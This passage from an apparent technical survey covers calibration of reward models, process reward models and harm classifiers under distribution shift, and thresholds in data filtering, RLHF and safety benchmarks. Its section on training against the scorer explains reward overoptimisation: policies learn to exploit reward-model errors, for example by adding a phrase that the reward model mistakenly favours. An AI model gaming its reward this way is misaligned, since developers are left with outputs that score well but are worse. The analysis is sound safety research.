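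This probability can fall because the two rewards move closer together or because their order flips. Moving closer together could even improve the calibration of an overconfident model, so the results don't show whether confidence changed in line with accuracy. Zang and colleagues also didn't test responses as badly damaged as the scrambled summaries, so the evidence that calibration becomes good again on very unfamiliar text still comes from one reward model and one artificial kind of damage.

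In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models take the prompt into account. They wrote four responses to the same request in different styles, then four versions of the request, each making a different response the best. For example, one version of a question about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to give teenagers at a workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would choose the same response for all four versions and be right in 25% of cases. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 49.3% of cases, and one 8-billion-parameter model did so in 31.1%.

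Zhou and Li measured ranking rather than calibration, but a calibrated model's average confidence must equal its accuracy. The best model was right on 70% of pairs of these responses, so its average confidence would also have to be 70% for it to be calibrated. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so an equally accurate model that kept an average confidence of 87%, as the one on English summaries seems to have had, would have an ECE of at least 17%.

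*RewardUQ* reports better calibration. Its reward models return a score and an estimate of uncertainty, based for example on how much several copies of the last layers disagree. The researchers tuned them on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs, aiming for an ECE of at most 5% there. On RewardBench, which includes difficult chat, safety and reasoning, the ECE was typically below 10%. The error may have doubled, but it was still lower than the 14.5% that LeVine and colleagues found on familiar summaries, though they used different models and data.

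*RewardUQ* also turns the uncertainty into upper and lower limits for each preference probability. The average error of these limits was usually below 4%. However, a limit adds to this error only when the true frequency lies beyond it, so limits of 0 and 1 for every pair would have zero error. The disagreement that produces the limits can also be spurious, because each copy can add its own offset to the rewards without changing its loss. The copies then appear to disagree about responses that they rank identically. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem by pulling all rewards towards zero during training.

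#### From two responses to four

Developers often use a reward model to choose the best of several responses, and a model that is calibrated on pairs isn't necessarily calibrated on that choice. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, prove that neither kind of calibration implies the other. One of their examples can be adapted to a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question. Suppose a third of people rank the answers from short to long, a third rank them from long to short, and a twelfth choose each of the four remaining orders. In every pair, exactly half of the people prefer each answer, so a reward model that gives all three the same score is right about every pair. But it also predicts that each answer is the favourite of a third of people, when only a sixth put the medium answer first.

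Thies and colleagues computed the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four candidate responses. More accurate models also tended to be better calibrated, but this relationship was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact requirements. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in these tasks because a small error can ruin a whole response. They did not compare familiar prompts with new ones, so their results don't show how well calibration holds up on new prompts.

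### Scoring unfinished solutions

A process reward model scores each step of a solution while a language model is still writing it. Developers use the scores to decide which partial solutions to continue, and often read them as the probability of reaching a correct answer. That probability depends on which model finishes the solution. Given the same sound first half, a strong model might reach the right answer seven times in eight and a weak one only one time in eight. A scorer that receives only the text has to give both cases the same score. Switching to a new language model therefore causes concept shift for that scorer, because the same text can now have a different probability of success and the scorer's input doesn't identify the model that will continue it.

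Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had six language models write eight solutions to each problem, then eight continuations from every step of each solution. They used the share of correct continuations to estimate the true probability of success from each step. The familiar problems came from MATH500, and the unfamiliar ones were 60 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows results for the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after a correction. "Solved" is the share of problems the language model gets right in a single attempt.

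| Language model | Solved, MATH500 | ECE before | ECE after | Solved, AIME | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 27.9% | 9.4% | 0.4% | 23.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 23.7% | 15.2% | 3% | 28.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 15.5% | 14.1% | 9% | 40.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 9.8% | 8.6% | 9% | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 13.1% | 9.1% | 8% | 47.6% | 7.6% |
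| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 14% | 50.8% | 6.9% |

The errors were mostly overestimates. On AIME, scores that were too high accounted for at least 96% of the squared error for every language model. Park and colleagues report that overestimation is worst for weaker language models, and on MATH500 the two weakest do have the largest ECE. On AIME, the order is nearly reversed. The smallest Llama model has the lowest ECE, and R1-Qwen-7B, which solves the most problems, has the highest.

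Differences in the average score explain part of this reversal. Since nearly all of the errors are overestimates, the average score exceeds the average success rate by about as much as the ECE. The small Llama model almost never succeeds on AIME, so its partial solutions must have received an average score of about 0.24. R1-Qwen-7B's partial solutions must have averaged more than 0.5. The R1 models learned from a larger model's long written reasoning, so their wrong solutions may look more convincing.

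#### Two corrections

Park and colleagues corrected the scorer by fine-tuning it on 500 problems from the MATH training set. The new version predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of a given language model's success probability instead of a single score. Simpler methods, such as temperature scaling, did much worse on AIME. They apply the same function to every score, whereas a fine-tuned scorer can use the type of question and the position of the step.

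After the correction, ECE is lower on AIME than on MATH500 for five of the six language models, partly because success on AIME is so rare that low scores are nearly always about right. When Park and colleagues weighted every score bin equally, regardless of how many solutions it held, the error on AIME after correction was still between 13% and 40%. Some of that is noise from nearly empty bins, but the rare high scores on hard problems may still be far too high.

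Overestimates have a direct cost when developers use the scores to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for a probability *C* of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For *C* = 0.99, this is 2 attempts if *p* is 0.9 and 44 if *p* is 0.1. On MATH500, the uncorrected scores resulted in about one attempt per problem for every language model. With these scores, the smallest Llama model solved 23% of the problems, compared with 48% when it always made 64 attempts. With corrected scores, it made 41 attempts on average and solved 46%.

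Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, point out that quantiles predicted separately can cross, so that the 90% quantile comes out below the 50% one. They instead use optimal transport, which finds the map that turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. On a line, this map keeps the points in order, so the quantiles can't cross. Their network learns the map from the process reward model's activations.

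With the Qwen scorer, the method reduced the Brier score on AIME by 66% on average. A simple version of quantile regression, which Ma and colleagues built for comparison, reduced it by 47%. But ECE was still at least 30% for five of the six language models, down from 56% or more. With an older scorer, Math-Shepherd, the correction made the scores worse on AIME, raising the average Brier score by 52% and the score for R1-Qwen-7B from 0.17 to 0.47. Testing only on the familiar MATH500 problems would have missed this, because the average Brier score there fell by 6%. Even that figure overstates the improvement, because the test included problems used to fit the map.

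The two studies don't settle which correction is better. Their uncorrected figures for the same scorer and language models differ widely, and Ma and colleagues' quantile regression is simpler than Park and colleagues' fine-tuning. But the Math-Shepherd result shows that a correction fitted on familiar problems can make calibration worse on new ones.

### Training against the scorer

Developers train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that a reward model scores higher. The reward model learned from older responses, so this training moves the policy towards text that the reward model has not seen. It also favours responses that the reward model overrates, along with good ones, because both get high scores.

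Suppose that all responses to a prompt are equally good, but 1% of them contain a phrase to which the reward model mistakenly gives 2 extra points. At its optimum, KL-regularised training with penalty strength β multiplies the weight of those responses by *e*^(2/β). When only one response in a pair has the phrase, the reward model predicts that 88% of people prefer it, but actually 50% do. The table shows what happens to pairs of responses written by the policy.

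| | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with the phrase | 1% | 36% | 97% |
| Pairs in which only one has it | 2% | 46% | 6% |
| ECE on the policy's own pairs | 0.8% | 17% | 2.4% |

The prompts and the reward model stayed the same, and a calibration test on the original responses would have found almost nothing wrong. The low ECE in the last column is misleading for much the same reason as the result on scrambled summaries. Nearly every response now contains the phrase, so the policy's responses differ little in score, but nearly all the scores are 2 points too high.

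Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised responses against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised responses have moved from the original ones. When they optimised by picking the best of *n* responses, the gain in the large model's score followed

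$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and further optimisation reduces true quality.

Park and colleagues give a more recent example that uses real correct answers instead of a stand-in judge. They had process reward models pick the best of up to 64 solutions. The table shows the share of MATH500 problems solved when ReasonEval-7B picked the solution. In the middle column, the number of solutions varied by problem and averaged about five.

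| Language model | One solution | Best of about 5 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 63.4% | 53.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 71.9% | 62.8% |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy rises and then falls, as in the earlier experiments. For the two R1 models, it falls from the start, and using the scorer to pick from 64 solutions gives much lower accuracy than picking at random. With 500 problems, differences of two or three points could be chance, but drops of 13 and 14 points are not. The other two process reward models raised accuracy for all six language models when picking from 64 solutions, so the outcome depends heavily on the scorer.

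Calibration did not predict which scorer would fail. Park and colleagues describe ReasonEval as fairly well calibrated even before correction and the Qwen scorer as poorly calibrated, although the Qwen scorer picked much better solutions. In the figures of Ma and colleagues, however, the two have similar Brier scores on MATH500. Calibration is measured as an average over all solutions, but picking the best of 64 depends only on the highest scores, so a few badly overrated solutions are enough to make the choice worse.

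Zang and colleagues trained two policies with each of ten reward models, one on clean data and one on altered prompts and responses. Five of the reward models had proved sensitive to realistic changes and five had not. The more sensitive the reward model, the more often the policy trained on altered data lost to the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This suggests that a weakness measured on fixed pairs carries over to the trained policy. The experiment did not track calibration as the policies changed during training.

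One proposed defence is to subtract a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each reward, so that the policy gains less from responses whose rewards are uncertain. This helps only if the uncertainty is high for the responses that the reward model overrates. If every model in an ensemble learned the same 2-point bonus for the same phrase, the bonus causes no disagreement and so no penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose work *RewardUQ* cites, found that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but do not eliminate it. *RewardUQ* tests its uncertainty estimates only on fixed benchmarks, so it remains unknown whether they would rise on the responses that a policy learns to write.

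## What goes wrong when an alignment pipeline uses one fixed threshold?

Developers compare harm scores with a fixed threshold at several stages of building and running a chatbot. They drop high-scoring documents before pretraining, penalise high-scoring responses during reinforcement learning, block high-scoring messages at run time, and count high-scoring outputs when they evaluate the finished model. A threshold that suits one domain but not another causes different problems at each stage.

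Suppose two domains, travel writing and war reporting, each contain a million documents, of which 1% are harmful. A classifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 in both, but its false positive rate is 0.02 on travel writing and 0.12 on war reporting, where harmless documents often describe killing.

| | Travel writing | War reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 19,800 | 118,800 |
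| Precision | 31% | 7% |
| Harmful documents left | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe rate a benchmark would report | 2.9% | 12.8% |

Anyone who read the last row as rates of harm would think that war reporting is more than four times as harmful as travel writing. When used as a filter, the classifier removes 13 harmless war reports for every harmful one.

False positives also tend to cluster. If a fifth of the harmless war reports are about massacres, and the classifier flags 52% of those but only 2% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is still 12%. Filtering out the flagged reports would remove more than half of the harmless reports about massacres from the training data.

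### Filtering pretraining data

Developers rarely derive a pretraining threshold from a probability of harm. *Dolma* (2024) documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), filtered with two small classifiers that its developers trained on Jigsaw's comment data. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the web text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on benchmarks, but the developers chose 0.4 because they needed the tokens. About two thirds of the text scored below 0.0004, so 0.4 is far above the median score.

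Developers can also choose a threshold by its effect on the finished model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried several thresholds and settled on 0.939. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, with no significant loss on other tests. They chose the threshold using these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well it works. The 0.939 threshold also can't be carried over to another classifier or corpus.

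The same experiment shows that test scores from one domain can mislead a developer choosing a classifier for another. On synthetic documents, a large prompted model had an F1 score of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned one had 0.94. But when Chen and colleagues added the prompted model as a second check on real documents, the filter slightly raised the trained model's accuracy on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suggest this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

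Filters for dangerous knowledge must miss very few documents, since a model can learn a good deal from those that remain. *DETER* (2026), which uses medicine as a test case, removes the highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of all tokens. This removes 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the removed documents are not medical. The threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

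Part of the waste comes from judging whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering single tokens avoids some of this loss. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which targets knowledge related to biological weapons, applies its classifier only to documents that a blocklist has flagged. This saves computing time and spares many harmless documents, but the classifier never scores a dangerous document that contains none of the listed terms.

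Corpora in several languages raise the question of whether to fix the score or the share removed. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) both set aside documents with a toxicity score above 3. The rule excluded 0.8% of a Portuguese corpus and 0.6% of a Hindi one. Nobody can tell from these shares whether the Hindi text is less toxic or simply gets lower scores. (Both teams kept the excluded documents as a separate subset, so a later user can undo the decision.)

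*Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual Swiss model, describes removing a fixed share of documents instead of using a fixed threshold. Its developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each, so a score of 0.7 doesn't have to mean the same in Polish as in Chinese. But the rule assumes that all nine languages need the same amount of filtering. If 2% of the documents in one language and 8% in another were toxic, even a perfect ranking would lead to removing 3% of the first language's documents unnecessarily and keeping 3% of the second's that should have been removed.

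*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a classifier that rates documents from 0 to 5 and treated the 4.7% that scored 3 or more as harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 then rated samples of the flagged documents again. Of 975 documents with the top score, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% benign, including safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records. Of the sampled documents that had scored exactly 3, it rated 85% below the threshold. The second rater is also a model. The audit covers only flagged documents, so it gives no estimate of how much harmful text the classifier missed.

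The developers kept the threshold despite this low precision. In their main runs, they keep each flagged document and insert a short comment written in the voice of the assistant they want to train. A false alarm then adds one needless comment, while a missed document gets none. Deleting the flagged documents would have removed a large amount of harmless text.

### What filtering does to the text that remains

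Even a light filter can change the balance of a collection. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, turned five million political tweets into embeddings and measured how far their distribution moved when they deleted the toxic ones. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{8}(\mu_1-\mu_2)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1\,\det\Sigma_2}}$$

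where Σ is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The first term measures a shift in the average tweet and the second a change in variety.

Deleting every tweet with a Perspective score above 0.8 removed 3% of them and shifted the distribution about as much as deleting four of 67 topics at random, which removed 6%. Deleting 3% of tweets at random had no effect. Nearly all of the shift was a loss of variety. The filter affected insults to politicians most, but it also affected tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter.

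Some of this is not a scoring error, and recalibration would not remove it. Habibi and colleagues point out that even a perfect toxicity score would distort the discussion if people argue about some topics more rudely than others. When they had a language model rephrase the toxic tweets politely, the distortion shrank, so the loss of rude language alone can't explain it.

Some filters remove more text about particular groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web text and counted the mentions of named people that were removed. The toxicity classifier from *Dolma* removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of those of Western men. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.13% and 0.11%, a much smaller gap. Part of the difference reflects what the sentences were about, since the occupation that filters removed most among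 Western women was pornographic actor.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared pretraining filters with guard models on sentences that mention gender or origin. The table gives the share of sentences flagged by three guards and by a list of sexual words that developers have used to filter pretraining data.

| | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
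|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary web text, because every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one filter. The differences between groups are still large, and they run in the same direction in all four rows. The word list has no threshold to adjust, so better thresholds could not have prevented the share of the loss it caused.

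Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guards flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages don't estimate the error rate across the web.

A toxicity threshold can exclude high-quality war reporting. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) classified documents from more than 90 snapshots of the web. Sensitive subjects, mostly news about topics such as war and protest, had the third-highest share of high-quality documents of any category, but they also had high toxicity scores. Using toxicity labels to decide how often a model should see each kind of document lowered its average benchmark score from 56.8 to 55.0 with one method and to 53.6 with another. Selecting for both low toxicity and high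 quality raised the score slightly.

Heavy filtering helped in *Dolma*, which shows that removing more text doesn't always harm a model's general ability, but it may do harm elsewhere. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that toxicity filtering makes a model less likely to write toxic text but also less able to recognise it. That would make the model a worse starting point for a developer who later wanted to turn it into a guard.

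### Limiting harm during reinforcement learning

A reward model trained on pairs of responses has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change how the responses compare. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) solved it by asking annotators to label each response as harmful or harmless, as well as to say which of two responses was more harmful.

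The cost model *C* learns from both. Let *y_h* be the more harmful response to a prompt *x* and *y_l* the less harmful one, and let *z* be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(C) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(z_h\,C(x,y_h)\big) + \log\sigma\big(z_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, so a cost of zero marks the boundary between them, at least on text like the training data.

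Training then maximises the expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \leq 0$$

where *d* sets a safety margin. In practice the policy learns from *R* − λ*C*, where *R* is the reward. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose medical questions are a new kind of prompt for the cost model, and it overstates the cost of every response to them by 1. Like any prompt offset, this doesn't change which medical answers the policy prefers for a given λ. But it raises the average cost, which raises λ for every prompt. If 40% of the prompts are medical and *d* is zero, the measured average is 0.4 too high, and training has to push the true average down to −0.4. The policy becomes more cautious about cooking and tax as well as medicine. If the cost model instead understated the cost by 1, the true average could rise to 0.4,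 and the policy could become more harmful on every subject while the constraint appeared to hold.

Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds and collected new labels on the current model's responses each time, which could move the zero back. Later methods change the constraint. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the limit to every prompt instead of the average, so that very safe answers to some prompts can't make up for harmful answers to others. A shifted zero would then mainly affect the prompts where it occurs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) trains against a deliberately strict limit and then tests whether the policy meets the real one with high confidence. The test allows for a small sample,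 but it relies on the same cost model and so can't detect a shifted zero.

OpenAI has moved away from a fixed threshold for some of its training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe response gets a low reward however helpful it is. This method has no threshold to set wrongly, but safety scores that are too low on medical questions would still reduce the reward for good medical answers.

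### Blocking messages at run time

Run-time filters often come with a default threshold, such as 0.5 for most guard models. Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI describes four severity levels and a default that blocks content rated medium or higher. An operator who keeps the default accepts whatever false alarm rate it produces on their own traffic.

Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) report in *aiXamine*, a platform for testing language models, that Google's Model Armor filter blocked code-related examples from the language model Fanar-7B, affecting a significant percentage of messages. Code often contains words such as "kill" and "attack" that are alarming only in other settings, though they don't say what set off the filter.

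Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons similarly flagged some real conversations that turned out to be harmless discussions of current events. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data don't capture well. An operator with a second check like this can keep the first threshold low and tolerate the false alarms, as long as it doesn't block users on the first flag alone.

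### Counting unsafe outputs

An evaluation gets its headline figure by counting the outputs that score above a threshold. Deniz and colleagues label a model's completion unsafe if its Perspective score is above 0.5, the same threshold Gehman and colleagues use. *ALERT* (2024), another safety benchmark, uses 0.7, which its developers took from Perspective's guidelines and then tuned by hand. Social scientists often use 0.8. The share of Habibi and colleagues' political tweets counted as toxic is 10% at 0.5, 5% at 0.7 and 3% at 0.8.

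The false positive rate can also swamp the quantity that the benchmark is supposed to measure. If a share π of outputs is harmful, the reported unsafe rate is

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\pi$$

If a developer halved a model's true rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate on travel writing would fall from 2.9% to 2.4%. On war reporting it would fall only from 12.8% to 12.4%, so the developer would see almost no improvement.

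Averaging over several tests doesn't solve the problem, because the average can hide large differences between domains. On the leaderboard in *aiXamine* (2026), a model listed as GPT-120B scores 72.4% overall, but 95.7% on one set of harmless prompts that it should answer and 14.8% on another. *aiXamine* does reduce one source of error by giving each judge prompts that fit its own risk categories.

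### When the filter also gives the grade

Suppose a developer filters the travel writing and the war reporting, trains a model on each, and then evaluates both models with the same classifier and threshold. The filter has already removed every document the classifier would flag, so a model that reproduced its training text exactly would get an unsafe rate of zero. But about 0.1% of its output would be harmful, because 1,000 harmful documents in each domain scored below the threshold. The unsafe rate would also not show that the filter had removed 118,800 harmless war reports.

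Hartmann and colleagues describe circular uses of Perspective. Companies used it to filter training data, and researchers used it to evaluate the resulting models. Researchers also trained new toxicity classifiers on its scores and judged them by their agreement with Perspective. A classifier that had learned Perspective's tendency to overrate the toxicity of African-American English would therefore score higher.

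Human ratings can provide a check that doesn't depend on the classifier. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) lowered models' Perspective toxicity scores and then asked people to rate the outputs. After strong interventions, the raters often disagreed with the high scores Perspective still gave. The models had also become worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, a decline that the toxicity score doesn't measure.

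A second classifier helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. *ALERT* avoided grading Llama 2 with Llama Guard, which is built on Llama 2, and used Perspective instead. That removes one obvious connection, but classifiers from unrelated organisations can still make the same mistakes. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the list of sexual words had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Some of that agreement must be correct, since sexual words do appear in harmful text, but the incorrect agreement would make a filtered model look safer than it is.

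### What providers advise

OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that it keeps upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that custom policies based on the scores may need recalibration over time. Hartmann and colleagues note that developers access the service through the name omni-moderation-latest, and that the model behind this name may change. When OpenAI introduced the current generation in 2024, it promised more consistent scores across future versions. In its guidance for Perspective, Jigsaw encouraged social scientists to experiment with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 rather than adopt a single value.

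OpenAI's warning is about a change of scorer. To deal with such changes, Hartmann and colleagues recommend using open models with clear version numbers and recording the version and threshold behind every result. New users or a new product can change the error rates just as much, and no provider will announce it.

### The case for a fixed threshold

Outsiders can easily audit a published threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier could rerun existing filters because the filters' developers had released the classifiers or described the rule. The reports on ten of the models they surveyed, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no strategy for filtering harmful text. A published threshold of 0.4, though imperfect, may do less harm than a carefully adjusted but undisclosed one.

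Fixed thresholds also take little compute. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used 579 GPU-hours to score a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens, compared with about 13,000 to write the comments for 51 million documents. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold by its effect on the finished model, which requires pretraining a new model for each candidate. Few developers would have enough compute to do that for every language and every source of text.

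A fixed threshold also makes it harder to choose a convenient result. A company that could pick a new threshold for each evaluation could report that 3% of the same tweets are toxic instead of 10%. Recalibration by anyone with a stake in the result therefore needs a safeguard, such as labels from outsiders or a rule published before the results are known.

A fixed threshold is most useful for comparisons over time. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that a common standard made studies comparable. If the same frozen classifier scores two models on the same prompts, and its error rates are the same on both models' text, then by the formula above the difference between their reported rates is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. The reported difference is smaller than the true one but has the same sign. The comparison fails when the models write differently. On war reporting, a change of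 style that lowered the false positive rate from 12% to 11% would reduce the reported rate by one percentage point, more than twice the effect of halving the true rate of harm.

Developers can keep much of the discipline of a fixed threshold by fixing a procedure instead. *Apertus* removes the top 5% in each language, so the threshold can differ between Polish and Chinese. This rule is as easy to publish and check as a threshold of 0.8, and it gives developers no more room to choose a flattering result.

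## How much can be repaired with unlabelled text from the new domain?

An operator who moves a scorer to a new domain usually has thousands of texts from it before any are labelled. Scoring them takes little effort and shows how the scores have shifted. Scoring alone can't show whether the old probabilities and thresholds still work, because two domains can contain exactly the same texts with different labels.

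Suppose a scorer sorts texts into those that sound threatening and those that don't. In the source domain, half of the texts are harmful, and 90% of the harmful texts and 10% of the harmless ones sound threatening. A text that sounds threatening is therefore harmful with probability 0.9, and any other text with probability 0.1. In the target domain, only 18% of texts sound threatening. Two explanations are consistent with this.

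| | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that sound threatening | 18% | 18% |
| Prevalence of harm | 10% | 24.4% |
| Threatening texts that are harmful | 50% | 90% |
| Other texts that are harmful | 1.2% | 10% |

A million more unlabelled texts would only give a more precise estimate of the share of texts that are threatening, which is 18%. They would not show whether the new domain differs by label shift or by covariate shift, and a filter that removes every threatening text performs very differently in the two cases. About half of the texts it removes are harmful under label shift, compared with nine in ten under covariate shift.

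Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, build a similar example from two overlapping normal distributions. They also prove that unlabelled text is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target domain unless an assumption leaves only one possible set of label probabilities. Estimating the accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

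The same problem affects thresholds. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that may return several plausible labels, with a separate threshold for each. Their argument carries over to a harm filter that has to catch 90% of harmful texts. Suppose sarcastic texts get low harm scores, and sarcasm is harmless in one domain but often harmful in another. If both domains contain the same texts, any rule based only on the texts must treat the domains alike. The rule has to flag some sarcasm to catch enough harm in the second domain, and those flags are all false alarms in the first. Han and colleagues prove that neither unlimited unlabelled data nor making some choices at random would help. They add that the result doesn't rule out repairs when the operator has good reason to assume label shift,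 covariate shift or a limit on how far the domains differ.

### Working back from the flag rate

Assuming label shift is convenient because it leaves only the new prevalence unknown. Lipton and colleagues estimate that prevalence with black box shift estimation, which needs only the scorer's decisions. For a filter with two outcomes, the method has four steps.

1. Measure the filter's true positive rate and false positive rate on labelled source texts.
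2. Run the same filter on unlabelled target texts and record the share *f* that it flags.
3. Solve for the prevalence π that would produce this flag rate.
4. Reweight the source data, or correct the scores, to match the new prevalence.

Under label shift the two rates are the same in both domains, so the third step is simple algebra:

$$f = \pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{f-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

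If a filter with rates of 0.90 and 0.05 flags 12% of the new texts, the estimated prevalence is 0.07/0.85, or 8.2%. With more than two classes, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix, which records how often each true class receives each predicted class. When half of the source texts are harmful, the matrix version of the example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.12\\0.88\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.025\\0.05&0.475\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_0\end{pmatrix}$$

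The left side holds the shares of target texts that are flagged and not flagged. The first column of the matrix holds the shares of all source texts that are harmful and flagged, and harmful and not flagged. The second column does the same for harmless texts. Inverting the matrix gives *w*₁ = 0.165 for harmful texts and *w*₀ = 1.835 for harmless texts, where each weight is the class's share of the target texts divided by its share of the source texts. A developer can retrain the scorer on the source examples with these weights. An operator can instead leave the scorer unchanged and apply the prior-odds correction, which turns a calibrated source score of 0.9 into 0.45.

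The method can work with a scorer that is uncalibrated and not very accurate, but the source must contain both classes, and the filter must flag harmful and harmless texts at different rates. If the rates were equal, the formula would divide by zero. A weak scorer's rates are close together, which makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 target texts and both rates known exactly, the standard error in the example is about 1.2 percentage points. For a filter with rates of 0.30 and 0.20, it would be about 13 points, because fluctuations in the flag rate are divided by 0.10 instead of 0.85. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove for any number of classes also grows as the scorer gets worse at telling the classes apart.

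A false assumption can cause a larger error than a small sample. Suppose the harmless texts have changed too, and the false positive rate in the new domain is 0.10. The correct answer is then 0.02/0.80, or 2.5%. An operator who still uses 0.05 would report more than three times as much harm as there is, and nothing in the calculation would look wrong.

The formula sometimes gives an impossible prevalence, which is a useful warning. If the filter flags only 4% of the new texts, for example, the estimate is −1.2%. With 500 texts this could easily be chance, but with 10,000 the standard error of the flag rate is only about 0.2 percentage points. The false positive rate must then have fallen below 0.05, so the shift isn't pure label shift. This check mostly misses a rise in the false positive rate, because a rise looks the same as an increase in harmful text.

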